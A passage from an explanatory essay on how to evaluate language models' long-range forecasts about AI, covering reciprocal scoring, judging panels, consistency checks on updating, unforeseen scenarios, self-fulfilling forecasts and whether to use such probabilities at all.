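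In a test of this incentive, 1,284 people forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, share prices and the weather less than a month ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. Their median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, where lower is better. The group predicting the panel was therefore about as accurate as the group predicting the outcomes, although it did slightly worse on a second measure that used each person's whole range of estimates.

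This shows that the incentive can make people try, but not that they can foresee the next decade. In a second experiment, in August 2020, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Both teams made much the same mistake, and reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for sharing a mistake.

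The method can also discourage people from using information that only they have. A forecaster who finds important evidence in an untranslated article has an incentive to ignore it if the other team is unlikely to find it. In the COVID-19 experiment, 12 of the 19 people who answered a follow-up survey said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, though their answers differed from their beliefs by only about 15% on average.

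Shared mistakes are the main problem with using reciprocal scoring for language models. Two copies of one model can predict each other's answers very well because they have the same training, even if neither knows anything about 2036. The scores would be more informative if a model had to predict the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters who had not seen any model's answers. Even then, a high score would mean that the model can imitate good forecasters, including their tendency to underestimate AI. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, and acknowledge that the gains may extend only one to five years ahead.

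### Leaving the verdict to a future panel

When nobody can write exact criteria for a question about AI in advance, the forecaster can name a person or panel to decide the answer in 2036. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament includes a question that resolves "yes" if the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. LEAP similarly uses a panel's vote, which led to the dispute about vote shares described earlier.

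A panel of judges can handle technologies and events that nobody foresaw, and can weigh evidence when official statistics are missing. But it doesn't shorten the wait, and the forecaster now has to predict the panel's verdict rather than the event itself. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, and the judges are right 90% of the time whether or not it happens. The chance of a "yes" verdict is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, which is close enough for many purposes. If the event has only a 1% chance, the same judges will say "yes" almost 11% of the time, and nearly all of those verdicts will be wrong. Panels are therefore a poor way to resolve rare branches unless the judges almost never make mistakes about them.

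The judges' standards may also shift as people get used to AI, so in 2036 they may not count a system as general intelligence even if everyone would have in 2026. Muehlhauser notes that human judges can make almost any vague forecast checkable, but often at a prohibitive cost. It would help to write down example cases now, with the verdict each should receive, and to choose replacement judges in case the original ones die or lose interest.

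### Watching the forecast change

Researchers can ask a model the same question about 2036 every month, each time giving it the latest news. Its answers should change with the news, but not in a predictable direction. By the law of total probability, today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts the model might give next year, weighted by how likely each piece of news is. If today's forecast is 20% but that average is 30%, today's forecast should be 30%.

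Evaluators can also test how much a forecast moves in total. If a forecaster responds correctly to news, the squared changes in a probability that starts at *p* should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the question resolves. For a starting probability of 20%, the expected total is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A forecast that goes from 20% to 50% and back twice has already accumulated 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, more than double that. A model whose forecasts move this much on many questions is overreacting to news.

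One question can't show whether a forecaster updates properly, because real news can push a forecast in the same direction several times in a row. Several AI forecasters repeatedly moved their dates earlier during 2026. They may have been adjusting too slowly, or progress may have surprised them each time. Some bad forecasters also pass both tests. If one-fifth of events like this one happen, a model could answer 20% every month for ten years, ignoring all the news, and still have the right average amount of movement, though all of it would come on the last day, when the question resolves.

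Forecasts are harder to compare over time when the model changes. A new model may give a probability of 30% where its predecessor gave 20%, either because it had access to more recent news or because it reasons differently. Running both models on the same evidence on the same day separates the two causes, as long as the developer still offers the older model.

*Hurdles* suggests chaining forecasts, which combines this approach with reciprocal scoring. A model could predict now what a panel of superforecasters will say in December 2027 about the chance of an international limit on AI training by 2036. That question resolves in a year, but a good answer shows only that the model can predict how the panel's opinion will change, and the panel could be wrong.

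### Futures that nobody listed

None of these substitutes can test a scenario that nobody thought of. *Hurdles* points out that updating probabilities on evidence works only if the true explanation is among those being considered. The rise of large language models surprised observers in general, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had spent years thinking about advanced AI. A careful set of AI scenarios from 2012 could have had coherent probabilities and sensible indicators and still have missed the technology that mattered most.

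The probability of an "anything else" branch is hard to check, since it resolves only once. Forecasters could get some evidence by writing many sets of scenarios for the next year or two and counting how often "anything else" happens. If it happens in 15% of one-year sets, giving it 5% over ten years would be hard to defend. The short-term rate is only a lower bound on the ten-year probability, because a decade leaves much more time for surprises.

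### Forecasts that change what people do

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance of happening if a government does nothing and a 5% chance if it acts, and the government will act only if the published forecast is above 10%. No published forecast can then be correct, because the chance falls to 5% if the forecast is above 10% and stays at 20% if it isn't.

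The model can avoid the contradiction by giving both probabilities, 20% if the government doesn't act and 5% if it does. But the government will either act or not, so only one of the forecasts can be tested. If it acts and no disaster happens, critics can call the warning false while supporters credit it with preventing the disaster.

In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started taking more notice of the danger after GPT-4 came out. Their earlier estimates may have been reasonable for a world that took less notice of it.

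Warnings can also speed up what they warn about. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, had done more than anyone else to accelerate it. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. *Hurdles* notes that Altman may have meant this to hurt. But if his claim is even partly true, a widely read forecast of rapid progress could attract the investment that makes it come true. Language models may strengthen this effect, because thousands of organisations can ask the same model and plan around the same answer.

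### Whether to use the numbers at all

Some people think nobody should put probabilities on events so far away. The sceptics whom Tetlock and colleagues describe argue that small disturbances grow until they overwhelm any forecast, and that apparent skill over long periods is luck. They worry more about people being falsely reassured that the unknowable is known than about missing a chance to improve foresight. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the long-range answers in a forecasting tournament read more like opinion polls than predictions. A language model adds to the risk of false reassurance because it will produce a precise-looking number for any branch of a scenario within seconds.

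The usual reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. If the ministry in the earlier example declines to prepare because rapid AI progress seems too unlikely, it is treating the chance as less than the 12.5% at which preparing becomes worthwhile. Tetlock and colleagues add that completely ignoring forecasters' records makes sense only to someone who is certain that the past no longer holds any information about the future.

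This argument supports making a judgement explicit, but it gives little reason to use a model's number. The ministry has to act as if the chance were above or below 12.5%, but that doesn't make a model's 15% more reliable than an official's 10%. The ministry might also decline for reasons unrelated to probability, such as having no money left.

The exact probability often doesn't matter. One participant in Rosenberg and colleagues' study argued that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. If a measure is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%, both groups' final medians support it, and they don't need to resolve their disagreement first. If it is worth taking only above 5%, the concerned group would take it and the sceptics wouldn't. The groups still disagreed after eight weeks of discussion,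 and a language model's answer of 6% shouldn't decide the matter.
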